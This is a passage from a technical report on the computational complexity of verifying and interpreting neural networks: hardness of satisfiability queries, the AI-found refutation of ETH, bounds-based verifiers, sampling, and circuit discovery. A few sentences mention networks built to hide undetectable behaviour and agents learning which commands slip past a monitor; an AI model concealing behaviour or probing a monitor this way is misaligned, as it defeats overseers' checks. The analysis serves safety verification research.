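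The proof builds a transformer of size polynomial in $N$ that checks the history of a machine with $2^N$ memory cells. The machine can go through about $2^{2^N}$ different memory contents before it stops. For $N = 10$, it has 1,024 cells, and the shortest text the transformer accepts may have to list about $10^{308}$ successive memory contents. Converting such a transformer into a finite automaton, for which satisfiability is easy to check, can therefore require a doubly exponential number of states.

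Because PSPACE is provably smaller than EXPSPACE, state space models with a fixed number of bits are strictly more c-interpretable for satisfiability than the transformers of Bergsträßer and colleagues. This does not show that a company should prefer a state space model for a particular task. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that a transformer can be exponentially smaller than any state space model that accepts the same texts, so the state space model may be too large to build.

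The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that what transformers can compute depends critically on depth, width, precision, positional encoding and input length. A deployed model has fixed values for all of these. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000, it has about $10^{469{,}897}$ possible inputs of full length. A program could in principle try every one, so undecidability does not apply to such a model. The EXPSPACE-hardness of satisfiability depends on texts that are far too long for its context.

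The most important result here is the NP-completeness for texts of length at most $n$, since a company that runs the model on 100,000 tokens has enough compute for algorithms that take time polynomial in that number. With this length limit, a prompt that produces an unsafe output is a short proof that the model is unsafe. As with ReLU networks, no known form of short safety proof works for every model.

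The limit on context applies to a single run of the model. But an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them later can use the file as extra memory. If its storage has no limit, the question of whether it will ever run a forbidden command can become undecidable again. A company can avoid this by asking only about single commands or a fixed number of steps.

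## How to read a hardness result

Even if a query is undecidable, NP-hard or W[1]-hard, a verifier may still answer it on the network that a company wants to install, because these hardness results concern the worst case. Some of them are theorems about every possible algorithm, while others depend on a conjecture, and one such conjecture turned out to be false in October 2026.

### What each result assumes

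| Result about a query | What it rules out | Assumption needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | Any algorithm that is always correct | None | Does this transformer encoder accept any text, however long? |
| EXPTIME-, NEXPTIME- or EXPSPACE-hard | Polynomial time | None | The same query for masked transformers with a fixed number of bits |
| PSPACE-hard | Polynomial time | P ≠ PSPACE | The same query for state space models with a fixed number of bits |
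| NP-, coNP-, $\Sigma_2^p$- or #P-hard | Polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Does this ReLU network allow any unsafe request? |
| W[1]-hard | Time $f(d)$ times a polynomial | FPT ≠ W[1] | Is the output of this network with $d$ inputs ever positive? |
| Needs time $n^{\Omega(d)}$, meaning at least $n^{cd}$ for some constant $c > 0$ | Anything much faster than listing the linear regions | ETH, now refuted | The same query |

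Exponential-time hardness needs no unproven assumption because more time provably solves more problems. A program $D$ can take the text of another program $p$, run $p$ on its own text for up to $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the text, and then give the opposite answer. If a polynomial-time program $q$ always gave the same answers as $D$, we could add comments to $q$, which lengthen its text without changing its answers, until $q$ finished on its own text in fewer than $2^n$ steps. $D$ would then give the opposite of $q$'s answer, so no such $q$ exists. Nobody has found an argument of this kind that separates P from NP.

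The assumptions differ in strength. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP, which implies P ≠ PSPACE. A stronger assumption gives more precise lower bounds but is also more likely to be false.

Comparing two hard problems can require a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete on decision trees and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete on ReLU networks. If P ≠ NP, neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but trees are strictly more c-interpretable for this query only if NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ also differ. The two classes would be equal if every coNP question had short proofs for its "yes" answers, and P ≠ NP does not rule that out.

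Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft, written about two years earlier, that gives two main reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people have failed to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. According to the draft, the second reason is more compelling, but unfortunately nothing similar supports two other popular conjectures. These were that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps, and that finding all shortest paths in a network takes about $n^3$. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in October 2026, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, so decades of failed attempts to find faster algorithms had been poor evidence. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of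 ETH, and raised it to 96% after the proof of Valiant's conjecture.

Assumptions can also become theorems. Many results about approximation depended on the *unique games conjecture*, but they now need only P ≠ NP, because OpenAI proved the conjecture in one of the manuscripts listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). As *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the main approximation methods.

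### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT on $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation by one of the company's models, and Anthropic published a proof by its own model. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both models found their algorithms on October 16, and Anthropic's needed 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

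Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with $n$ variables, $m$ clauses and a fixed number of items per clause, it is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. Exhaustive search has the exponent $n$. The new exponent is $n$ multiplied by $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for every constant $c$. OpenAI's Lean proof has $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$. That multiplier also shrinks to 0, so the Lean version refutes ETH too.

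The multiplier shrinks extremely slowly. The table gives its size with logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1.

| Variables | Multiplier of $n$ in the exponent |
|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ = 65,536 | 1 |
| $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.75 |
| $2^{256} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{77}$ | 0.5 |
| $2^{1024} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{308}$ | 0.31 |
| $2^{65536} \approx 2 \times 10^{19728}$ | 0.06 |

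Even with this optimistic constant, the formula would need about $10^{77}$ variables before the exponent halved. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above $10^{10000}$ variables, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. That threshold would correspond to a hidden constant of about 12.

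Practical SAT solvers use a different method, *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. From each contradiction it derives a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

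Simpler proofs followed within weeks. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote one that gives up some speed for clarity. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

### What the refutation changed for verification

Froese and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to conclude that listing a network's linear regions is essentially the fastest way to verify the network. Their networks encode the search for a clique of $k$ nodes, all connected to each other. ETH implies that no algorithm finds such a clique in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, where $o(k)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than $k$.

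The proof of that implication starts with *3-colouring*, the problem of giving each node of a graph one of three colours so that connected nodes differ. ETH implies that this also takes exponential time. For example, we can divide a graph of 120 nodes into ten groups of 12, each with at most $3^{12}$ = 531,441 colourings. We then build a new graph with one node for every valid colouring of every group, and connect two nodes if they come from different groups and their colourings do not clash. A clique of ten nodes contains one colouring per group, and none of them clash, so together they form a valid colouring of the original graph.

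Trying every combination means checking up to $3^{120} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{57}$. If an algorithm could find a clique of ten in time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, it would need only about $3^{36} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{17}$ steps, times a factor that depends on the clique size. As the number of nodes grew, and the number of groups slowly grew with it, the exponent would fall below any fixed fraction of the number of nodes, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would be false.

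ETH has turned out to be false for another reason, so the argument no longer proves anything about cliques or networks. The failure of ETH does not supply a faster algorithm for either. Fortnow points out that it does not make the consequences of ETH false, and listing the regions may well still be close to the best possible method. The same is true of many other lower bounds. Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

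W[1]-hardness has also lost some support, but less. If FPT and W[1] were equal, cliques would have a fixed-parameter algorithm and ETH would be false. But ETH can be false without FPT and W[1] being equal, because an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes slightly less than exponential time does not give a fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques. Before October 2026, anyone who believed ETH therefore also had to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. Now FPT ≠ W[1] has to be justified separately.

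One reason is a theorem by Downey and Fellows about programs that may make arbitrary guesses. They proved that deciding whether some series of guesses leads such a program to accept within $k$ steps is W[1]-complete. With $n$ options at each step, there are about $n^k$ series. A fixed-parameter algorithm would have to find the right series for every program without trying most of them, which seems implausible for much the same reason as P = NP does. No comparable theorem supported the two conjectures that Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted.

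ETH also gave a lower bound in terms of network size. The network built from a formula has $2n + m$ units, and a lemma by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane lets us assume that $m$ is proportional to $n$. A verifier therefore had to take time $2^{cr}$ on some networks with $r$ units. This bound no longer has this support either, but the new algorithm is not useful as a verifier because it solves formulas, and translating a network into a formula can add a great many variables.

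Fortnow gives the same explanation for why the algorithm does not speed up subset sum or the travelling salesman problem. Suppose the translation turned an aircraft network with 300 units into a formula with 90,000 variables. An algorithm that takes $2^{n/100}$ steps on a formula with $n$ variables would then take $2^{900}$ steps, whereas checking every pattern of active units requires solving at most $2^{300}$ linear programs.

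### Counting queries and Valiant's conjecture

The algorithm that refuted ETH also counts satisfying assignments, but it saves time only on inputs of the same enormous size. Whether counting can be done in polynomial time is still open. The November 2026 proof of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, seems directly relevant because the conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, and computing the permanent is a counting problem.

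Suppose agent A may use machine 1 or 2, agent B machine 2 or 3, and agent C machine 3 or 1. A matrix can represent these options with a row for each agent, a column for each machine, a 1 for each permitted pair and a 0 elsewhere. Its permanent is the number of ways to give each agent its own machine, which is 2 here (A, B and C get machines 1, 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 1). Valiant proved that computing the permanent is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1, so a fast algorithm for it could be used to quickly answer every counting query in this report's tables on ReLU networks with binary features.

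Anthropic proved that an *algebraic circuit*, a diagram of additions and multiplications, needs size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ to compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix. OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. If the constant hidden by the $\Omega$ is 1, Anthropic's bound equals $n^3$ for a matrix with $2^{27}$ (134 million) rows and $n^4$ for one with $2^{64}$ rows. The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is far below the size needed by the best known method, which Aaronson puts at about $2^n$.

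Algebraic circuits only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also inspect a number's digits, compare two numbers and choose its next step based on what it finds. Fortnow warns in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algebraic circuits could therefore be much weaker than ordinary computation. A randomized algorithm can easily decide whether an algebraic circuit of polynomial degree computes anything other than zero, but the matching question for logical formulas is NP-complete. The theorem that VP ≠ VNP does not show that #P-complete counting queries need more than polynomial time.

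The theorem does apply to counting by a pass over a d-DNNF. The pass multiplies at each AND and adds at each OR, so the compiled circuit becomes an algebraic circuit of about the same size. A small d-DNNF for the agents and machines would give a small algebraic circuit for the permanent, which the theorem excludes. Researchers already knew that this constraint has no small DNNF, but the new proof rules out every counting method that only adds and multiplies weights.

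### Worst cases and ordinary cases

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for verification fails on infinitely many queries. The theorem doesn't imply that any of those queries involve a network somebody would train. The networks in the hardness proofs encode formulas, cliques or tilings, and there is no obvious reason why training on real requests would produce them.

SAT solvers handle the enormous formulas that arise in practice, yet they can fail on random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables. They also have trouble with formulas encoding the claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing. This is obviously impossible, but Haken proved in 1985 that refutations of such formulas by *resolution*, the form of reasoning behind CDCL, grow exponentially with the number of holes. His theorem does not depend on any assumption about P and NP because it concerns one method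 of proof. A solver that can also reason by counting avoids this exponential growth.

A theorem about typical networks would need a mathematical description of the networks that training produces, and nobody has one that is both accurate and simple enough to use. Evidence about how hard queries are on typical networks therefore comes from experiments, and results for one kind of network and query may not carry over to another.

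How much a hardness result matters also depends on who built the network. A company that trains its own monitor can reasonably hope for an ordinary case, but a supplier with something to hide can choose a hard one. Cryptographic constructions show that, under standard assumptions, some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

### How verifiers avoid most of the search

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2025. It first computes limits on each unit's output, then searches only where those limits are too loose to settle the query.

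The gap function $x - \mathrm{relu}(2x-1)$, which the proof that verification is NP-hard used to penalize inputs other than 0 and 1, shows how the limits work. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the true gap lies between 0 and 0.5. The crudest method treats the two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the gap must lie between −1 and 1. A better method keeps track of $x$ by placing the relu between two straight lines. With $z = 2x - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1,

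$$\alpha z \leq \mathrm{relu}(z) \leq \frac{z+1}{2}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The upper line equals $x$, so the gap is at least $x - x = 0$. The lower line with $\alpha = 1/2$ gives a gap of at most $x - \frac{1}{2}(2x-1) = 1/2$. Both limits are now exact. The α in the verifier's name refers to slopes like this one, which it adjusts to tighten the limits.

In larger networks some slack usually remains. The verifier then *branches*, picking a unit and treating its active and inactive cases separately. The β stands for the extra terms that account for these choices. If the limits prove a case safe, the verifier discards it along with every pattern of active units it contains.

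A verifier doesn't need to branch on a unit that cannot switch between active and inactive. Suppose the monitor reads scores from four detectors and the company asks about scores within 0.05 of $(1,1,1,0)$. The weighted sum is 4 at that point and can fall by at most $0.05 \times (2+1+1+1) = 0.25$. The hidden unit therefore stays active, and one calculation proves that the monitor blocks all these requests. Verifiers do best on small changes to a given input because most units keep their state.

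This approach works poorly on the network built from a formula. The lower limit on every gap is 0, so the limits do not rule out all inputs being 0.5 with no penalty. Every three-item clause then has a penalty of 0 too. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the true minimum is at least 1, but the lower limit stays at 0 until the verifier has branched often enough to force a clause to fail. With 400 variables, that could take up to $2^{400}$ cases.

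Trained networks are usually easier to verify than the worst case, but only up to a point. Reluplex handled the aircraft networks despite their enormous number of activation patterns, and the developers of α,β-CROWN report that it scales to image networks with millions of parameters. But De Palma and colleagues already had serious problems with timeouts at about 230,000 ReLU units.

Language models are much larger. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their current models, but Brown and colleagues published the dimensions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It has 96 layers, each with 49,152 hidden units at every token. This comes to 4.7 million units per token and 9.7 billion for a full context of 2,048 tokens, about 42,000 times as many as in the largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested. A safety query about a language model also usually covers a huge variety of prompts rather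 than small changes to one, so few units would keep the same state across all of them. Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap.

### Partial answers and estimates

A *complete* verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. An *incomplete* one may return "unknown", which is often worth accepting for the gain in speed. For example, computing linear bounds once, without branching, takes polynomial time even in the worst case. This does not conflict with coNP-completeness because the method may return "unknown" for a safe network.

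| Method | Can it prove that an unsafe input exists? | Can it prove that none exists? | Can it measure the unsafe share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | Yes, given enough time | Yes, given enough time | Not from a single query |
| Linear limits without branching | No, unless every input is unsafe | Sometimes | Gives an upper limit if applied to separate regions |
| Automated attack | Sometimes | No | No |
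| Random sampling | Only if unsafe inputs are common enough | No | Yes, within a margin of error |
| Pass over a d-DNNF | Yes | Yes | Yes, exactly |

A company can run an attack and a bound calculation on the same query. If the attack succeeds, the network is unsafe for that query, and if the bounds are tight enough to rule out a violation, it is safe. If both methods fail, the company still doesn't know whether the network is safe, and it can restrict the query, run a complete verifier or change the network.

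Approximation helps with some queries more than others. On ReLU networks, even roughly counting the inputs with output 1 is hard, because any method accurate to within a fixed percentage must distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that this is the only real obstacle, since a randomized algorithm with an oracle for NP questions can estimate a count to within any chosen percentage. A verifier or SAT solver can take the oracle's place.

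We can estimate the size of a set by repeatedly halving it until nothing is left. The monitor blocks 8 of its 16 requests. Requiring $x_1 = x_2$ leaves 4 of them, adding $x_2 = x_3$ leaves 2, and adding $x_3 = x_4$ leaves only $(1,1,1,1)$. A fourth condition, that an odd number of features are present, leaves none. The set was halved three times before it became empty, so we estimate a count of about $2^3 = 8$. These conditions happen to halve the set exactly, but a real program chooses conditions at random and repeats the process to reduce the error. It needs many solver calls, but it never has to list the inputs.

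Sampling is simpler and works on a model of any size, since it only requires running the model. If $N$ independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. Whether that is low enough depends on how often the model runs. After a million clean tests, an agent that makes ten million requests a day could still cause up to 30 failures a day. Showing that it causes fewer than one a day would take about 30 million clean tests.

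Sampling works very well for the original monitor. At the rates assumed earlier for the four features, the dangerous request $(0,1,1,0)$ has probability $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 6.3\%$, so the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is about 0.15%. Sampling still misses very rare unsafe inputs, such as the single satisfying assignment of a formula with 100 variables.

Sampling works best for queries about averages. Computing exact Shapley values is #P-complete for ReLU networks, but random trials can estimate them. Each trial reveals the features in a random order, draws the hidden ones at random, and runs the model twice, just before and just after revealing the feature being measured. The difference between the two outputs is an unbiased estimate of that feature's Shapley value. For a yes/no model with independent features, about 74,000 trials estimate the value to within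 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

These figures are valid only if the tests come from the same distribution as the requests the model will receive. An agent that learns which commands get through, or an attacker who looks for them, changes the distribution of requests. The failure rate measured beforehand then no longer bounds how many failures occur, but a proof that covers every request in the stated set still holds.

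## Questions about the circuits inside a network

The queries so far concern which outputs a network gives for which inputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which algorithm a trained network uses to compute those outputs, and which parts of the network carry it out. If an unsafe behaviour depends on a small part of a network, engineers might be able to find that part and switch it off.

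A *network circuit* is a subset of a neural network's components that researchers believe accounts for some behaviour. The components may be single neurons or larger parts, such as a language model's attention heads. Network circuits are unrelated to the compiled circuits that knowledge compilation produces. Searching for network circuits is called *circuit discovery*. Its most common test case is *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a language model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

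### Switching components off and swapping their values

The monitor can be written as a network with four hidden units, one for each minimal combination of features that it blocks:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_3 - 1),$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_4 - 1), \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2).$$

It blocks a request when $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4 \geq 1$. On the request $e = (1,1,1,0)$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ output 1 and the other two output 0.

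*Ablation* replaces a component's output with a fixed value, usually zero or the component's average over many inputs. If we set $h_1$ to 0 on $e$, the monitor still blocks the request because $h_2$ is still 1.

*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from a different input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network. For the monitor, the clean run could use $e$, and the corrupt run $(0,1,1,0)$, the same command without administrator rights. All four hidden units output 0 in the corrupt run, and the monitor allows the request. The third run mixes the two, in one of two directions:

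- *Denoising* copies a clean value into the corrupt run. With $h_1 = 1$ the monitor blocks the request, so $h_1$ is sufficient to restore the decision.
- *Noising* copies a corrupt value into the clean run. With $h_1 = 0$ the monitor still blocks the request, so $h_1$ is not necessary.

A language model has far too many components to test every combination. ACDC, a widely used method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through the connections one at a time, starting near the output. It removes a connection if doing so barely changes the model's output.

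### Seven aims as queries

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) restates the aims of circuit discovery as precise queries about ReLU networks, with single neurons as the components. Local queries cover a finite list of known inputs, and global queries cover every possible input. The table applies the local queries to the monitor's hidden units on $e$.

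| Query | Answer for $e$ | What the answer makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| *Sufficient*: which neurons give the same output with all others removed? | $\{h_1\}$ or $\{h_2\}$ | Running the small part by itself |
| *Necessary*: which set shares a neuron with every sufficient network circuit? | $\{h_1, h_2\}$ | Disabling every sufficient network circuit |
| *Ablation*: which neurons change the output if removed? | $\{h_1, h_2\}$ | Switching the behaviour off in the whole network |
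| *Clamping*: which neurons change the output if fixed at a given value? | $\{h_1, h_2\}$ at 0 | Forcing a different output |
| *Patching*: which neurons carry the output over if their values are copied from $e$ to other inputs? | $\{h_1\}$ or $\{h_2\}$, for $(0,1,1,0)$ | Steering or editing the network |
| *Robustness*: does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a tested set? | Yes for $k = 1$, no for $k = 2$ | Predicting which damage is harmless |
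| *Gnostic neurons*: which neurons respond to one list of inputs but not to another? | $h_1$, for requests with administrator rights and deletion | Editing a concept |

The necessary set and the ablation set are the same here because every hidden unit pushes towards blocking. In a network where some hidden units push the other way, a set may pass the ablation test without being necessary. Removing it changes the output, but a smaller part of what remains would still give the original output.

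A globally sufficient network circuit needs all four hidden units, because each unit is the only active one on some request. For example, the request $(1,1,0,0)$ activates only $h_1$. The unit $h_2$ alone is enough for $e$, but it gives the monitor's answer on only 12 of the 16 requests.

### How hard the queries are

| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient network circuit with at most $k$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
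| How many sufficient network circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Do at most $k$ neurons change the output if removed, clamped or patched? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Is there a necessary set with at most $k$ neurons? | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in $\Pi_2^p$ |
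| Which neurons are gnostic? | P | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal network circuit | P | Open |

The local sufficiency query is in NP because a removed neuron always outputs 0, so checking a proposed network circuit takes only one run per listed input. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete on ReLU networks. Free features can take either value, so checking a sufficient reason means considering every combination of those values.

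To prove that the query is NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues encode the clique problem. Suppose a graph has nodes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and edges $ab$, $ac$, $bc$ and $cd$, and we want three nodes that are all connected. The network has four layers:

1. One input neuron, which outputs 1.
2. One neuron for each node, which copies the input.
3. One neuron for each edge, which is active only if the neurons for both of its ends are active.
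4. One output neuron, which outputs 1 if at least three edge neurons are active.

The whole network outputs 1, and the query is whether some circuit of at most eight neurons also outputs 1. Such a circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three edge neurons, which leaves room for three node neurons. The edges $ab$, $ac$ and $cd$ don't fit because they touch four nodes, but $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$ touch only the three nodes that form the clique.

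This network has only four layers, one input and weights of 0 and 1, however large the graph is. Keeping a network shallow therefore does not make the query tractable. Looking only for small network circuits does not help either, because the circuit that encodes a clique of ten nodes has only 57 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the query is W[1]-hard even when the depth, the largest weight and the size of the network circuit are all parameters, so it has no fixed-parameter algorithm for them unless FPT and W[1] are equal.

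The global query is harder because a proposed network circuit has to match the network on every input, and checking that is a coNP problem. The proof uses formulas that are true under every assignment and asks whether at most $k$ of a formula's parts are enough to keep it true. In "$a$, or not $a$, or $b$", the first two parts are enough. The network has two neurons for each part of the formula, and the output depends on the parts that remain. Another neuron shuts off the output on some input if a neuron that represents a variable is removed, so the network circuit can only be made smaller by dropping parts of the formula.

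The NP-complete queries can at least be translated into a formula for a SAT solver, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest. For a large language model, though, the formula would have to describe every neuron's arithmetic on every listed input.

Finding a sufficient network circuit remains hard even if the circuit may be slightly larger than necessary. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. For patching, no such algorithm can guarantee even a solution at most 100 times the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out algorithms that are right on all but a few instances, that are right with high probability, or that are always right and usually fast.

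### Queries that stay tractable

An algorithm can easily find gnostic neurons by running the network on both lists of inputs and comparing each neuron's values with a threshold. A neuron that responds to a concept might have no effect on the output, but the query remains tractable with an added test for such an effect.

Checking robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of neurons tested, because the algorithm can try removing every subset of them. For 20 neurons, that is about a million subsets. This works for a list of known inputs, but for a guarantee about all inputs, the number of input neurons has to be small too.

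For sufficiency and patching, Adolfi and colleagues propose an easier target, the *quasi-minimal* network circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with a known *breaking point*, a neuron whose removal changes the circuit's output. The other neurons may be unnecessary. The algorithm for finding such a circuit chooses an order for removing the neurons, which gives a sequence of ever smaller networks. For the monitor on $e$, the order $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ gives five networks.

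| Removed | Remaining hidden units | Decision on $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | Block |
| $h_1$ | $h_2, h_3, h_4$ | Block |
| $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | Allow |
| $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $h_4$ | Allow |
| All | None | Allow |

The algorithm does not need to compute the whole table:

1. The full network blocks $e$ and the empty one allows it, so the decision must change somewhere in between.
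2. The algorithm tests the network in the middle, with $h_3$ and $h_4$. It allows $e$, so the decision changes somewhere in the first half.
3. The algorithm tests the network halfway between the first and the third, with $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$. It blocks $e$.
4. The last two networks tested are neighbours in the sequence. The algorithm returns $\{h_2, h_3, h_4\}$, with $h_2$ as the breaking point.

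Each test halves the part of the sequence left to search, so a network with a million neurons needs about 20 runs. The search works even if the decision switches back and forth along the sequence, because it only has to find one place where the decision changes. For patching, the sequence runs from no neurons patched to all of them patched.

The result contains two unnecessary neurons, $h_3$ and $h_4$, which output 0 on $e$. Removing $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_1$ first leads to $\{h_2\}$ alone, so it helps to start with the neurons that seem least important. The circuit's breaking point also need not be a breaking point of the full monitor. Removing $h_2$ changes the small circuit's decision, but in the full monitor $h_1$ is enough to keep the request blocked.

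### Do quasi-minimal network circuits explain failures in practice?

Network circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour on a dataset often fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that computational complexity explains this. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard queries, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal network circuits. Its results are therefore likely to be unfaithful outside the dataset, contain unnecessary parts, and vary a great deal. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) confirm part of this argument in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove that a standard greedy pass, which tries to remove each component once, reaches a quasi-minimal network circuit at some point, while stronger kinds of minimality need more checks.

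A network circuit for the monitor can mislead an engineer. Suppose the dataset contains $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$, which the monitor blocks, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which it allows. A greedy search in the order $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ removes $h_1$, keeps $h_2$ and $h_3$, and removes $h_4$. The resulting circuit, $\{h_2, h_3\}$, agrees with the monitor on the whole dataset and on 14 of the 16 possible requests. But neither unit depends on $x_2$, so an engineer would conclude that the monitor ignores deletions. The circuit allows $(1,1,0,0)$, a deletion with administrator rights, but the monitor blocks it.

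The error comes from reading the answer to a local query as the answer to a global one. A better algorithm for the local query would not have prevented it, because two hidden units are the fewest that can handle the dataset, and a computer with unlimited time could have returned the same answer as the greedy method. Researchers don't ask the global query because of its computational complexity.

Experiments on language models show how common such failures are. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of the same task, for example with two or three people in an IOI sentence, and found a network circuit for each. They measured *faithfulness* with the score

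$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the network circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 matches the full model. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had network circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In one model, the network circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

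Rai and colleagues explain this differently from Adolfi and colleagues. They think a model uses different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. To test this, they mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box. The network circuit for additions scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one for box questions scored 0.12 on additions. A single network circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on box questions, and 98% of its connections were also in at least one of the two separate circuits. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network circuit is a single mechanism.

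The prediction about unnecessary parts has better support. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on IOI in the language model GPT-2, with removed connections set to zero. ACDC kept 2,195 connections on average and reached 87.5% accuracy. They also intersected circuits found by another method, searched the connections that remained, and found three that reach 86.7% on their own. The comparison slightly disadvantages ACDC, which is designed to preserve all of the model's output probabilities, not just the choice between two names.

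The results also vary as predicted. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within a layer, which should not matter. When they used patched values instead of zeros, the network circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), small changes to the data or the settings led to very different network circuits. The researchers trace part of this variation to the fact that a single component's effect differs greatly from one input to the next, even when they measure it exactly. A perfect search algorithm would not remove that part. One response is to prove that a component would stay in the network circuit after limited changes to the dataset, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) does.

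Some apparent failures come from the score itself. If the full model's lead on an example is only 0.1 and the network circuit's is 0.5, the score is about 5, although the two leads are close. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that extreme scores on such examples do not indicate major defects. Evaluations can also hide real defects by keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those that the search rejected. Many studies do this, and Makou and colleagues found that it can raise the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

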